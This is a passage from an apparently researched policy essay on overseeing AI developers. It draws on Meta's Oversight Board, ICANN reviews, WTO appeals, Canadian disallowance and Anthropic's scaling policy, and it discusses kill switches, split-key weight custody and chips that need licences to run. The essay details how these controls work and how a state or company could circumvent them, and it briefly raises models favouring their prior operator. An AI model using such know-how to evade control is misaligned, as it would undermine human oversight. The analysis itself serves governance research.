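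That November Meta did ask for advice, on extending community notes to other countries. The Board answered in March 2026 that Meta should exclude, or treat with great caution, repressive regimes, countries heading into major elections and regions at war. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the Board did not tell Meta to stop the expansion. In September Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) said in a statement that some of them certainly had the risk factors on its list, and that it was still waiting for a report on how Meta would decide where to go beyond testing, but it credited Meta with following its advice to test before expanding.

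A dispute in Brazil shows the limits of such advice. Before the presidential runoff in October 2026, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of suppressing his content. Meta denied favouring anyone and said technical errors had deactivated some of his advertisements. The Board said Meta "must do more" to make its enforcement transparent and consistent. Brazil's top electoral court gave the company 24 hours to prove it was treating both candidates equally, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026).

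The Oversight Board's formal powers let it correct individual cases but not change policy, which is what critics conclude about company-founded panels in general. The Board still influences policy through its recommendations. It had made 317 by August 2025, and it counts about three-quarters of them as carried out, in progress or already part of Meta's practice. This count is generous, because Meta had published evidence of full or partial implementation for only 107, about a third.

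But some of those changes were large. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and no other word led to more removals. After asking the Board for advice, Meta allowed the word in more contexts. The Board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing it then rose by 19.5%. News from the Middle East may explain part of the rise, but the advice probably affected more posts than all of that year's binding rulings together, because Meta was willing to take it.

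### Three rulings against ICANN

ICANN is a non-profit company in California that decides which domain endings, such as .com, exist and who runs them. Anyone materially harmed by a board decision can start an Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators judge whether the decision broke ICANN's bylaws. A committee of governments advises the board. In the three best-known cases the board lost, it had rejected an applicant after governments objected.

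The first case was about .xxx, a proposed internet domain for pornography that ICM Registry wanted to run. ICANN's board agreed in 2005 to negotiate a contract, but rejected the application in 2007. In February 2010 the panel found, by two votes to one, that the board had not applied its documented policy neutrally and fairly. It also held that its ruling was advisory, because the bylaws required the board only to consider it. ICANN nevertheless reopened the application and approved a contract in March 2011.

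In the .africa case, DotConnectAfrica Trust was competing with a South African registry that the African Union supported. After governments objected to the trust, ICANN stopped evaluating its application in 2013. The panel ordered ICANN not to give .africa to the rival during the case. It also declared its rulings binding. Applicants had signed away their right to sue ICANN, so an advisory review would have left them with no real remedy.

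The trust won in July 2015, and ICANN resumed evaluating its application. The application then failed because the trust could not show enough support from African governments, and ICANN gave .africa to the rival in 2017. When the trust sued, a California judge held that it was bound by its earlier statement to the panel that it could not go to court. ICANN has always insisted that panel rulings from this period were advisory, according to *Amazon IRP Panel Notes the Precedential status of DCA Trust .Africa* on DomainingAfrica, a site very critical of ICANN.

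The retailer Amazon applied for .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru, which share the Amazon region, objected, and ICANN rejected the application in 2014. In July 2017 the panel found that the board had broken the bylaws by deferring to the governments without making its own reasoned judgement. It recommended that the board "promptly re-evaluate" the applications, according to CircleID's *ICANN to reconsider the Amazon domain applications* (2017). BTW Media notes that the ruling did not require ICANN to approve them. That September the board asked one of its committees for options, according to Digital Watch's *New ICANN resolution on .amazon*. The board accepted Amazon's proposal in May 2019 after long talks with South American governments, and .amazon went into service in 2020, almost three years after the ruling.

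All three winners had to go back to the board that had rejected them. This was partly reasonable, since the arbitrators could judge whether ICANN had broken its rules but not whether African governments supported the trust. But if a panel can only send a decision back, the organisation may make the same decision again and give better reasons for it. An AI developer that had cut off a hospital's access could do this within a week, and the hospital would have to start a new appeal.

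### Washington's approval of the root zone

Until 2016 the US government could have stopped any of these domains, because every change to the root zone needed its prior approval. The root zone is the master list of domain endings and the servers that answer for them, and the whole world uses it. ICANN, a private organisation, prepared each change under a contract with the US Commerce Department, an office of the department approved it, and the American company Verisign then published it.

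The department treated this as a check on whether ICANN had followed its procedures. It disliked .xxx, for instance, but let it through in April 2011. Lawrence Strickling, the official responsible, wrote to the European Commission that reversing ICANN's decision unilaterally would not be in America's long-term interest. Many governments already resented Washington's role, and a veto would have strengthened their case for moving the naming system to the UN.

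In March 2014 the US Department of Commerce announced that it wanted to hand over its role, and its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Changes to the root zone no longer need any government's approval.

### What ICANN's community can veto

The groups that take part in ICANN's work wanted their own check on it to replace the American one. New bylaws took effect that same October and gave powers jointly to five groups, known together as the Empowered Community. The five represent the managers of internet addresses, the operators of national domains such as .fr, the businesses and other interests behind generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments.

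The community can reject ICANN's budget or dismiss the whole board if four of the five groups agree. It can also remove individual directors and reject ordinary changes to the bylaws, and the board cannot change the most important bylaws without the community's approval. If the community rejects a budget, a caretaker budget keeps essential work going, so it can use this veto without shutting down the internet's naming system. When the community challenges a board decision that followed the governments' advice, the governments' group has no vote, which is a working example of the rule that excludes an interested party.

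The community is not known to have rejected a budget or dismissed a director, and its powers have not been tested in a serious dispute. ICANN consults the groups on drafts, so it may settle most objections before they reach a vote.

The 2016 bylaws also made the arbitrators' rulings binding and let the community itself bring a case. The arbitrators still cannot run ICANN. In 2021 a panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws in handling the .web domain, but it left the initial decision on who should get .web to ICANN.

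### Who would complain about an AI developer?

An appeal needs someone who was harmed by a decision and learned of it early enough for a ruling to help. Only some of an AI developer's decisions meet this condition.

| Decision | Who could complain | Would they know in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a user | The user | Yes |
| Refusing a country access | Users there, or their government | Yes |
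| Changing the model's written objectives | Users whom the change harms | Perhaps only after months |
| Releasing model weights | Victims of later misuse | No |
| Starting a very large training run | Nobody yet | No |

Appeals are best suited to refusals of access and suspensions. If a developer cuts off a whole country, the government could complain for everyone, with better lawyers than a hospital could afford. Users should still be able to complain on their own, because a government may not care that a dissident newspaper has lost access, and may even have asked the developer to cut it off.

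A panel for AI disputes would need to act faster than Meta's or ICANN's. Even the Oversight Board's expedited procedure can take longer than the June directive lasted. Interim orders offer a remedy, as in the .africa case, where the arbitrators preserved the status quo before they decided who was right. The panel could order the developer to keep serving a hospital while it heard the case. It should be more reluctant to do this for a user whom the developer accuses of cyberattacks, and might allow only an older, weaker model in the meantime.

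A large developer might also suspend far more users than any panel could hear appeals from. The panel could choose test cases and require the company to apply each ruling to every account it closed for the same reason. Meta's promise on identical posts partly does this, but the words "when feasible" let the company decide how widely to apply a ruling. The panel could ask how many accounts the developer restored after each ruling, and check a sample.

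Since no one is naturally placed to complain about a training run, the rules could give someone that role, for instance a public advocate with the right to bring cases, much as ICANN's community can. But the advocate would have to learn of the run before it started, and the developer would have to wait for the ruling. That amounts to notice with a standstill, and prior approval is simpler for decisions like this.

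### Panels for AI companies

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), Board members Yoshino and Lemos propose that AI companies set up similar bodies. Each panel would have members from around the world who serve fixed terms and whom the company could remove only for cause. The company could not take back the panel's funding. The panel would publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to its advice as well as to its binding decisions. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in recommending the Board as a model, but they call it "far from perfect".

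They also criticise Anthropic's existing arrangements. The agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust is not public, the trustees serve only one-year terms, and nobody can enforce the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The trust elects directors but does not hear complaints, so a user whom Anthropic has suspended cannot appeal to it.

The founding Board member who wrote for Just Security wants an industry-wide fund to pay for oversight, so that no panel depends on a single company. Such a fund would remove one of the Board's main weaknesses. The same article recommends that panels recruit their own members, as the Oversight Board does now, although Meta chose many of the Board's first members.

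Neither proposal would clearly stop a company from changing its rules after losing a case. Yoshino and Lemos partly address this by suggesting that a panel apply standards the company cannot change, such as international human rights law. That would help a user who had lost access because of a political opinion, but human rights treaties offer little guidance on how strong a model's safeguards against cyberattacks should be.

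Powers like those of ICANN's community could fill some of this gap. An AI developer might agree that it could not change its rules on access, or the main principles in its model's constitution, if four of five groups objected. The groups might represent users, national governments, independent safety researchers, businesses that depend on the model and the developer's own staff. Choosing the groups would cause long disputes, and the developer would try to fill them with its allies. But a veto over rules would cover decisions that affect everyone slightly and so give nobody a strong reason to appeal.

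The Oversight Board wants to do some of this work itself. In July 2026 it published a study of how ten AI models might restrict free expression. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that no company besides Meta had yet publicly shown interest in working with the Board. In April, GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reported that Meta had not agreed to let the Board work for other companies.

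## Making a reversal take effect when the developer runs the machines

When the Oversight Board overturns a removal, Meta's employees restore the post, because the Board has no access to Facebook's servers. An international body that ordered an AI developer to withdraw a model would likewise depend on the company's staff to do it. If they refused, the body could not send anyone into the data centres, which the host state's police protect.

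Even the host state might find it hard to enforce a reversal itself. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. Officials might not know which buildings the system was running in, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. If the company would not cooperate, the realistic option would be to go to court. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

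The Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require frontier developers to build a way to shut their systems down quickly and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. The companies would still build the switches themselves, as they promised to do in Paris. The bill had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that a switch can sit at any layer of an AI system. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the simplest one disconnects users from the data centre, which works because external data centres host nearly all current AI systems. In June, Anthropic was able to turn off two models and leave the others running. Cutting the power to a building would also have stopped the other models there and any other customers' work.

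These switches can only stop a model, so they would not help a country that the developer had cut off. Reversing that decision means keeping a model running, which requires someone outside the company to have a working copy and the machines to run it on.

### Splitting the key to the weights

Forethought would divide control over the weights among the nine founding states. The project would encrypt the weights, scrambling them so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, could read them. A computer could then split the key into nine shares, one for each founder. Under this form of k-of-n approval, with k = 6 and n = 9, any six shares could rebuild the key, while five would reveal nothing about it.

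The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key among several holders in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). A holder with one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses at 7. To require six of nine holders, the computer uses a curve with powers of x up to the fifth, which takes six points to determine. Real systems use far larger numbers and a special arithmetic that ensures too few points reveal nothing about the key.

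Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible". Splitting a key is easy, but the chips must hold a model's weights in readable form while it runs. Once six founders have supplied their shares, the model can keep running until somebody stops it, and a founder that changes its mind cannot take its share back. Four founders can therefore block a model before its first use, but the split key alone does not let them withdraw it later. For that, the machines would have to erase the readable weights at intervals, perhaps once a week, and require six shares again, even if the operator did not want them to.

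The key also protects only the copies that the project has encrypted with it. The company that trains a model handles unencrypted weights during training, and the founders would not control a copy made then. Founders of a new project can arrange custody before training starts. But a body that asked an existing developer to hand over its weights for splitting would have to trust the company not to keep a copy.

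The United States would hold most of the votes in this project but only one of the nine shares of the decryption key. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt a model without American help, and half of the project's computing power would be on their territory. In principle, they could restore service to a country that the American operator had cut off. Forethought presents the encryption as a safeguard against an American takeover and does not discuss this use, which may be the most valuable one for countries that depend on the models.

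### How many states should it take to shut a model down?

Under the same proposal, the project's data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to them. Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. The switches are meant for use if the United States seizes the data centres, so they must work without American consent. This rules out requiring unanimity, but the text is consistent with requiring any number of founders from one to eight to agree.

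Suppose each of nine holders would consent to a sound request with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The request would pass 91% of the time if at least six holders had to consent, but only 13% of the time if all nine did.

The main danger of a shutdown switch is that someone will use it by mistake. If each of the nine founders has a 2% chance per year of doing so and any one of them can shut the system down, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17% a year. Hospitals would lose the system this way about once every six years. If two founders had to act together, the chance would be at most 1.3% a year, because two would have to make the mistake in the same year and at the same time.

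A higher number also makes the switch harder to use when it is needed. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the United States refuses to act and each of its eight allies has only a 20% chance of daring to act against it.

| Founders needed | Mistaken shutdown in a year | Needed shutdown, each of nine 80% likely to act | Needed shutdown against US wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
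| 1 | 17% | Almost certain | 83% |
| 2 | 1.3% | Almost certain | 50% |
| 3 | 0.06% | Almost certain | 20% |
| 6 | Almost nil | 91% | 0.1% |
| 9 | Almost nil | 13% | Impossible |

A threshold of two founders seems the best compromise for the switch. The six-of-nine rule suits decryption, but it would make the switch nearly useless against the country it is meant to restrain.

These figures depend on the founders judging independently, which they may not do. If one false report would fool all nine, the risk of a mistaken shutdown stays at 2% no matter how many of them have to agree, so the founders would need separate sources of information about the model. Allies also watch each other, so the first government to defy Washington might make it easier for a second to do the same.

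Half of the switches would be in American buildings. After a seizure, it would be up to the US government to maintain them and keep them connected, so the other founders could count on stopping only the half of the machines in their own territory.

### Chips that stop without permission

A chip could instead stop working unless it keeps receiving permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes this because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline and in an unknown location.

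His design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations. The allowance falls with every operation, and when it reaches zero the block stops an essential part of the chip. Because each licence fits only one random number, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of one of Nvidia's H100 chips.

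Several independent parties could hold the signing keys jointly, with some minimum number of them required to agree to each licence. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. After a refusal to renew, chips on seven-day licences would therefore run for another three and a half days on average, and up to seven. The refusal would still have taken effect soon enough to matter in a dispute like the one in June, which lasted 18 days.

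*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious device. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could enforce rules, for instance that the chip may train a large model only if several states have approved the run. It could also encrypt a model's weights whenever they leave the enclosure, so that they run only on approved chips with their safeguards in place. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

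The same technology might help countries that fear being cut off. A developer could place its model on sealed chips in another country. That country could then use the model permanently but could not copy or alter it. Petrie and colleagues call this irrevocable access. If Canada had held such chips in June, the American order would not have stopped its hospitals from using Fable. But if the model later proved dangerous, an international body could not withdraw it from Canada either.

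This kind of control also does not cover every use. A chip can identify which model is running but, as Petrie and colleagues admit, it cannot determine whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair or to exploit.

### Changing the rules on the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states could share control over the rules. In the basic version, a small group of major states, the approvers, must all sign any change. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, perhaps a majority, can extend the old ones, but if the rules expire without an extension, the chips lock down.

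Under this version, the host state could veto a rule that withdrew its developer's model. But it could not extend the old rules alone, so a majority of the others could stop the chips by refusing to renew. This is a crude reversal, because it stops every model on those chips along with the one in dispute. It also makes blackmail possible, because with three approvers and a majority needed for extensions, any two could threaten to shut down the third's chips. Without extensions the danger would be greater, because a single state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign new rules.

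The alternative is to require k of n votes to approve a rule change. To block a change by itself, a state then needs more than n − k votes, which means at least four under a six-of-nine rule. (Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, which is one vote too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, because otherwise the other states could combine against one of them, perhaps to force a leading AI country to share its technology.

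Frequent renewal makes deadlock a serious problem. If each of nine states signs with a probability of 0.8 and renewal requires six signatures every three months, each renewal succeeds 91.4% of the time, and the chance of a lapse during the year is 30%. With weekly renewals, that chance rises to about 99%. If five signatures are enough to extend the old rules, each quarterly renewal succeeds 98% of the time, and the chance of a lapse during the year is about 8%.

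If approval lapses, the chips could fall back on a baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. It would always allow small-scale computing, and perhaps the use of models that the approvers had once declared safe. Hospitals could then keep working during a deadlock, and states might accept k-of-n voting more readily. But if a model's approval can never lapse, nobody can reverse it when the model turns out to be unsafe. A review body should therefore keep the power to remove a model from the baseline, with a high threshold and a long notice period. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions.

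### What anyone has built so far

Nobody is known to have built an AI chip that needs the consent of several states to run. In the April 2026 survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. He calls joint cryptographic control of training runs speculative and finds no prototype. He rates on-chip off-switches one step higher, as technically plausible but in need of research.

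Some of the necessary hardware features already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys built in during manufacture, checks that its internal software is genuine, and counts its own operations. But Nvidia added these features for commercial customers, who rarely have to worry about a government with physical control of the machines. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and correcting a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

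Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip firms began in January 2027, states could first rely on it between mid-2032 and early 2035. Chip makers would probably include such licences only if regulation or a treaty required it, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes similar licences as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies.

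Until then, a review body would have to use simpler means. Ansari judges that inspectors could physically inspect sites and cloud providers could suspend customers today. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, because they consider remote checks too immature. Petrie and colleagues suggest locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras for early versions of their system. None of these measures can stop a model by force, but inspectors on site would know within hours whether the company had obeyed.

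### Handing the system to another operator

If a developer keeps defying the body, the last resort is to give the system to someone else. Forethought's plan makes this legally simple because the project would own the models, but the United States could veto a change of contractor. A body that supervised a private developer would not own the models, so it could not hand them over.

A successor would need the hardware, the records, and people who knew how to use them. The hardware includes the data centres, the contracts for power and chips, and the right to enter the buildings. The records are the weights, the training code and data, the test results, and the history of past failures and how the staff dealt with them.

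The people needed to run the machines may be the hardest thing for an outside body to get. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back in less than a week. The board had clear legal authority over the company but could not replace its chief executive. An outside body that tried to replace the whole management would probably meet more resistance, unless the staff thought the company was behaving dangerously.

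Handovers can go smoothly when the operator owns little of what it runs. In June 2018 the British government ended a private company's contract to run trains between London and Edinburgh, and a state-owned operator took over without interrupting the service. The company leased its trains and did not own the track, the staff moved to the new operator, and the government kept an operator in reserve for such cases. Even a friendly handover can be slow if nobody has prepared for it. Intelsat, for example, took until 1979 to move management from Comsat to its own staff.

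A dominant developer can mostly ignore the threat of being replaced as operator. Suppose its system is worth $200 million a day more to users than the best alternative, and a successor would need 180 days to get it running again. Replacing the developer would then cost users $36 billion. No sensible body would do that over a decision that cost users $5 billion, and the developer knows this. The further ahead the developer is, the more each lost day costs and the longer a less skilled successor is likely to need.

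Preparation would help more than stronger wording in the treaty. If a standby operator could take over in 20 days, the cost would fall to $4 billion and the threat would become credible. The body could require the developer to keep its records in order, deposit copies of its code with a third party, and let the standby's engineers run part of the service. Using more than one contractor, which Forethought allows for, would serve the same purpose, but each additional company with access to the weights would increase the risk of a leak. AI systems that do much of the engineering might eventually make a handover easier, because a successor that received the models would need fewer of the old staff. The successor would first have to check that the models did not favour their previous operator.

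### Withholding chips and chip-making machines

States that cannot reach the data centres may still control something the developer needs. Forethought lists several threats that America's partners could make, besides closing their markets, to bring America into a joint project. They could threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them, supply China instead, or ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. They could use the same threats later to enforce a ruling.

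The strongest of these involves extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make the most advanced types of chips in 2023. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate this production. He considers controls on chips and chip-making equipment usable now, since the United States and its allies already apply them against China. These controls will become less effective as more countries learn to make the chips.

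Such penalties work slowly, because they affect future chips and leave existing ones running. If a developer expects to double its computing power in a year, then six months after its supply stops it has about 30% less than it would have had, and after a year half as much. But it can still run every model it has today, including the one the body wants withdrawn. Withholding lithography machines takes even longer to affect the developer, because a factory would first have had to install the machines and make chips with them. An embargo could punish a developer that trained its next model in defiance of a ruling, but it would not get a cut-off hospital reconnected that month.

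The countries that would have to impose the penalty may also be unable or unwilling to do so. Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence, so it is very unlikely to stop supplying American companies because an international body orders it to. The Netherlands has more freedom, but ASML makes key parts of its machines in California, so the United States could retaliate. Withholding new machines from a chip factory would also reduce supply for every company, including those that obeyed.

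### If the host state takes the machines

The main risk to all these arrangements is that the host state decides to break them. Split keys, switches and sealed chips may restrain a company whose own government wants it to comply, but a government that controls the buildings has plenty of time to try to get around them. Petrie's design is mainly a defence against wealthy private groups, and protection against states is a more ambitious aim. Ansari does not think anyone can make interference impossible, so he recommends hardware that reveals it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. The other states would then know that the host state had broken the agreement and would have to respond.

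Whether the prospect of a response would deter it depends partly on its lead. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model with two rival states. A state gains nothing by breaking the agreement first if

U × (1 − c) × w < 1

where U is the value of winning an AI race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and w is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. They suggest U = 1.5 and c = 0.1 as reasonable figures. The agreement then holds as long as w is below 0.74.

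They also write that the agreement is stable for any w if c, the chance of catastrophe, exceeds 1/U. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U instead, so with U = 1.5 the chance would need to be above one third rather than two thirds. This makes agreements somewhat easier to sustain than they suggest.

A dominant developer changes the result. If its host state is 95% sure of winning, the left-hand side is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.28, so the state gains by breaking the agreement. To deter it, penalties would have to reduce U to about 1.17, removing two thirds of what it would gain by winning. An embargo on chips and machines might do that over several years, but not if the host state expected its AI to give it a decisive advantage within a year.

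## Why reserved powers lapse and what keeps them in use

Reserved powers usually end because the holder stops using them, a member state keeps the body from working, or the party that promised to obey withdraws its promise. An open breach of the agreement, such as a host state seizing the data centres, is less common.

### Canada's power to annul provincial laws

Canada's constitution of 1867 requires every province to send its new laws to the federal government. The federal cabinet can annul ("disallow") any of them within a year, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance*. The cabinet doesn't have to show that a law is unconstitutional, and has annulled some as "contrary to reason, justice and natural equity".

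Early cabinets used this power freely. Dalwood (2024) counts 65 laws annulled between 1867 and 1896, 31 more by 1920 and another 16 by 1943. The total of 112 matches the encyclopedia's figure, although Dalwood elsewhere gives 121. The last law annulled was a wartime Alberta ban on selling land to "enemy aliens" or to Hutterites, a Christian group that farms communally. The power, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1938, is still in the constitution.

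Frequent use had made the power hated. Ottawa used it particularly against Manitoba and British Columbia, which turned it into a western grievance, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies. The Centre's *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?* (2019) explains that later prime ministers preferred to leave disputes to judges whenever a court could decide whether a province had exceeded its powers. Unlike a judge, a prime minister who strikes down a popular law needs votes in that province. Doing nothing was also easy, because a provincial law stands unless the cabinet acts.

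Once the federal power to annul provincial laws had gone unused for decades, using it would have looked like an attack on provincial self-government, however flawed the law. In 1961 Saskatchewan's lieutenant governor used a related power to leave a bill for Ottawa to decide. The federal government had not expected this and quickly approved the bill. In 2019 opponents of Québec's Bill 21, which bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, called on Ottawa to annul it. They had good reason to, because Québec had invoked a constitutional clause that shields a law from most challenges based on fundamental rights. Ottawa let the law stand; annulling it would have given Québec's separatists a strong argument for independence.

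Canada has never repealed the power either. A constitutional package of 1971 would have abolished it, but the reforms of 1982 left it in place, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019). The paper considers future use extremely unlikely, except perhaps to prevent a province's illegal secession. Britain's own power to annul Canadian laws was never formally repealed, but a conference in 1930 declared that Britain could no longer use it because it was inconsistent with Canadian sovereignty, according to *E. Legislative Power* on the legal database vLex.

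Canada probably lost little when its reserved power lapsed, because its courts took over most of the review work. An AI review body would have no courts to take over its work. If it went ten years without reversing a decision, the host state would probably treat its first reversal as a hostile act.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), one state stopped a busy appeals court from working. When a panel decides whether a state has broken the trade rules, the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Every WTO state must consent to each appointment, and from 2017 the United States refused. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a new appeal, and today all seven seats are empty.

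A WTO panel's ruling cannot take effect until any appeal is over, so a losing state can suspend it indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void".

In September 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs, as did the Biden administration, 도 recounts in the Korean newspaper article *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*. Other losing states have also used appeals as a loophole, including Indonesia after a 2022 ruling on its nickel exports. WTO members have made 25 such appeals so far, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

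The American complaints have some substance. According to 도, the United States objects that the Appellate Body often missed its 90-day deadline, let its own members finish cases after their terms had ended, and treated its past rulings almost as binding precedents. The United States also claims to have found 56 examples of the body creating rights and obligations that WTO members had never agreed to. 도 suspects that the real motive is that many rulings restricted the measures the United States uses to protect its industries. Whatever the motive, the United States gained something close to a veto over rulings against it without leaving the organisation.

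On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the empty seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. It was the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, Brazil requested a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States objected, which can delay a panel only once. But if Brazil wins, the United States can again block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Members are also discussing whether to make panel rulings final, which would prevent such appeals, but that change would also need American consent.

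In 2020 a group of WTO members, including the European Union and China, created an interim arrangement in which they promised not to block rulings by appealing into the void and to take appeals to arbitrators whose decisions bind both sides. The group now has 61 of the WTO's 166 members, and its arbitrators have resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The WTO's director-general argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of success because the main achievement is the promise not to block rulings. This is fair, but the arrangement binds only the states that join, and the United States, which caused the problem, has not joined.

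### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic could rewrite its own commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that the policy began as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

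Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for changing the earlier policy. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post on the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could force an expensive pause.

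The founding member of Meta's Oversight Board who wrote for Just Security accused Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" the policy's central safeguard. "Quietly" seems unfair, because Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, but it did remove the safeguard. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. But they conclude that honesty about the constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

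They were less alarmed than other critics partly because a footnote in the old pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy could influence regulation without its commitments being "ironclad". Many people had still taken the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

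Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to change course later, and a reserved power exists for the same reason. A member of Anthropic's board wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose any change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect.

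Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July, and some of the changes strengthened it. The trust can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In the July version, the company also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where it has not promised to do so.

Two narrower promises to delay remain, and the first roughly covers the situation of a dominant developer. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic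 will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. For both promises, Anthropic alone judges whether the condition holds.

In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei, its chief executive, considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. So a company can pause without having pledged to, but nobody outside Anthropic could have demanded this delay or can extend it.

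Amodei now wants legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a complete halt but proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself. Mathur writes that regulators could block both releases and internal training under Amodei's plan. Nolan reports that Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one, and that Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. The difference gives some idea of how much more a company might accept if its rivals had to do the same.

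### When it pays to obey

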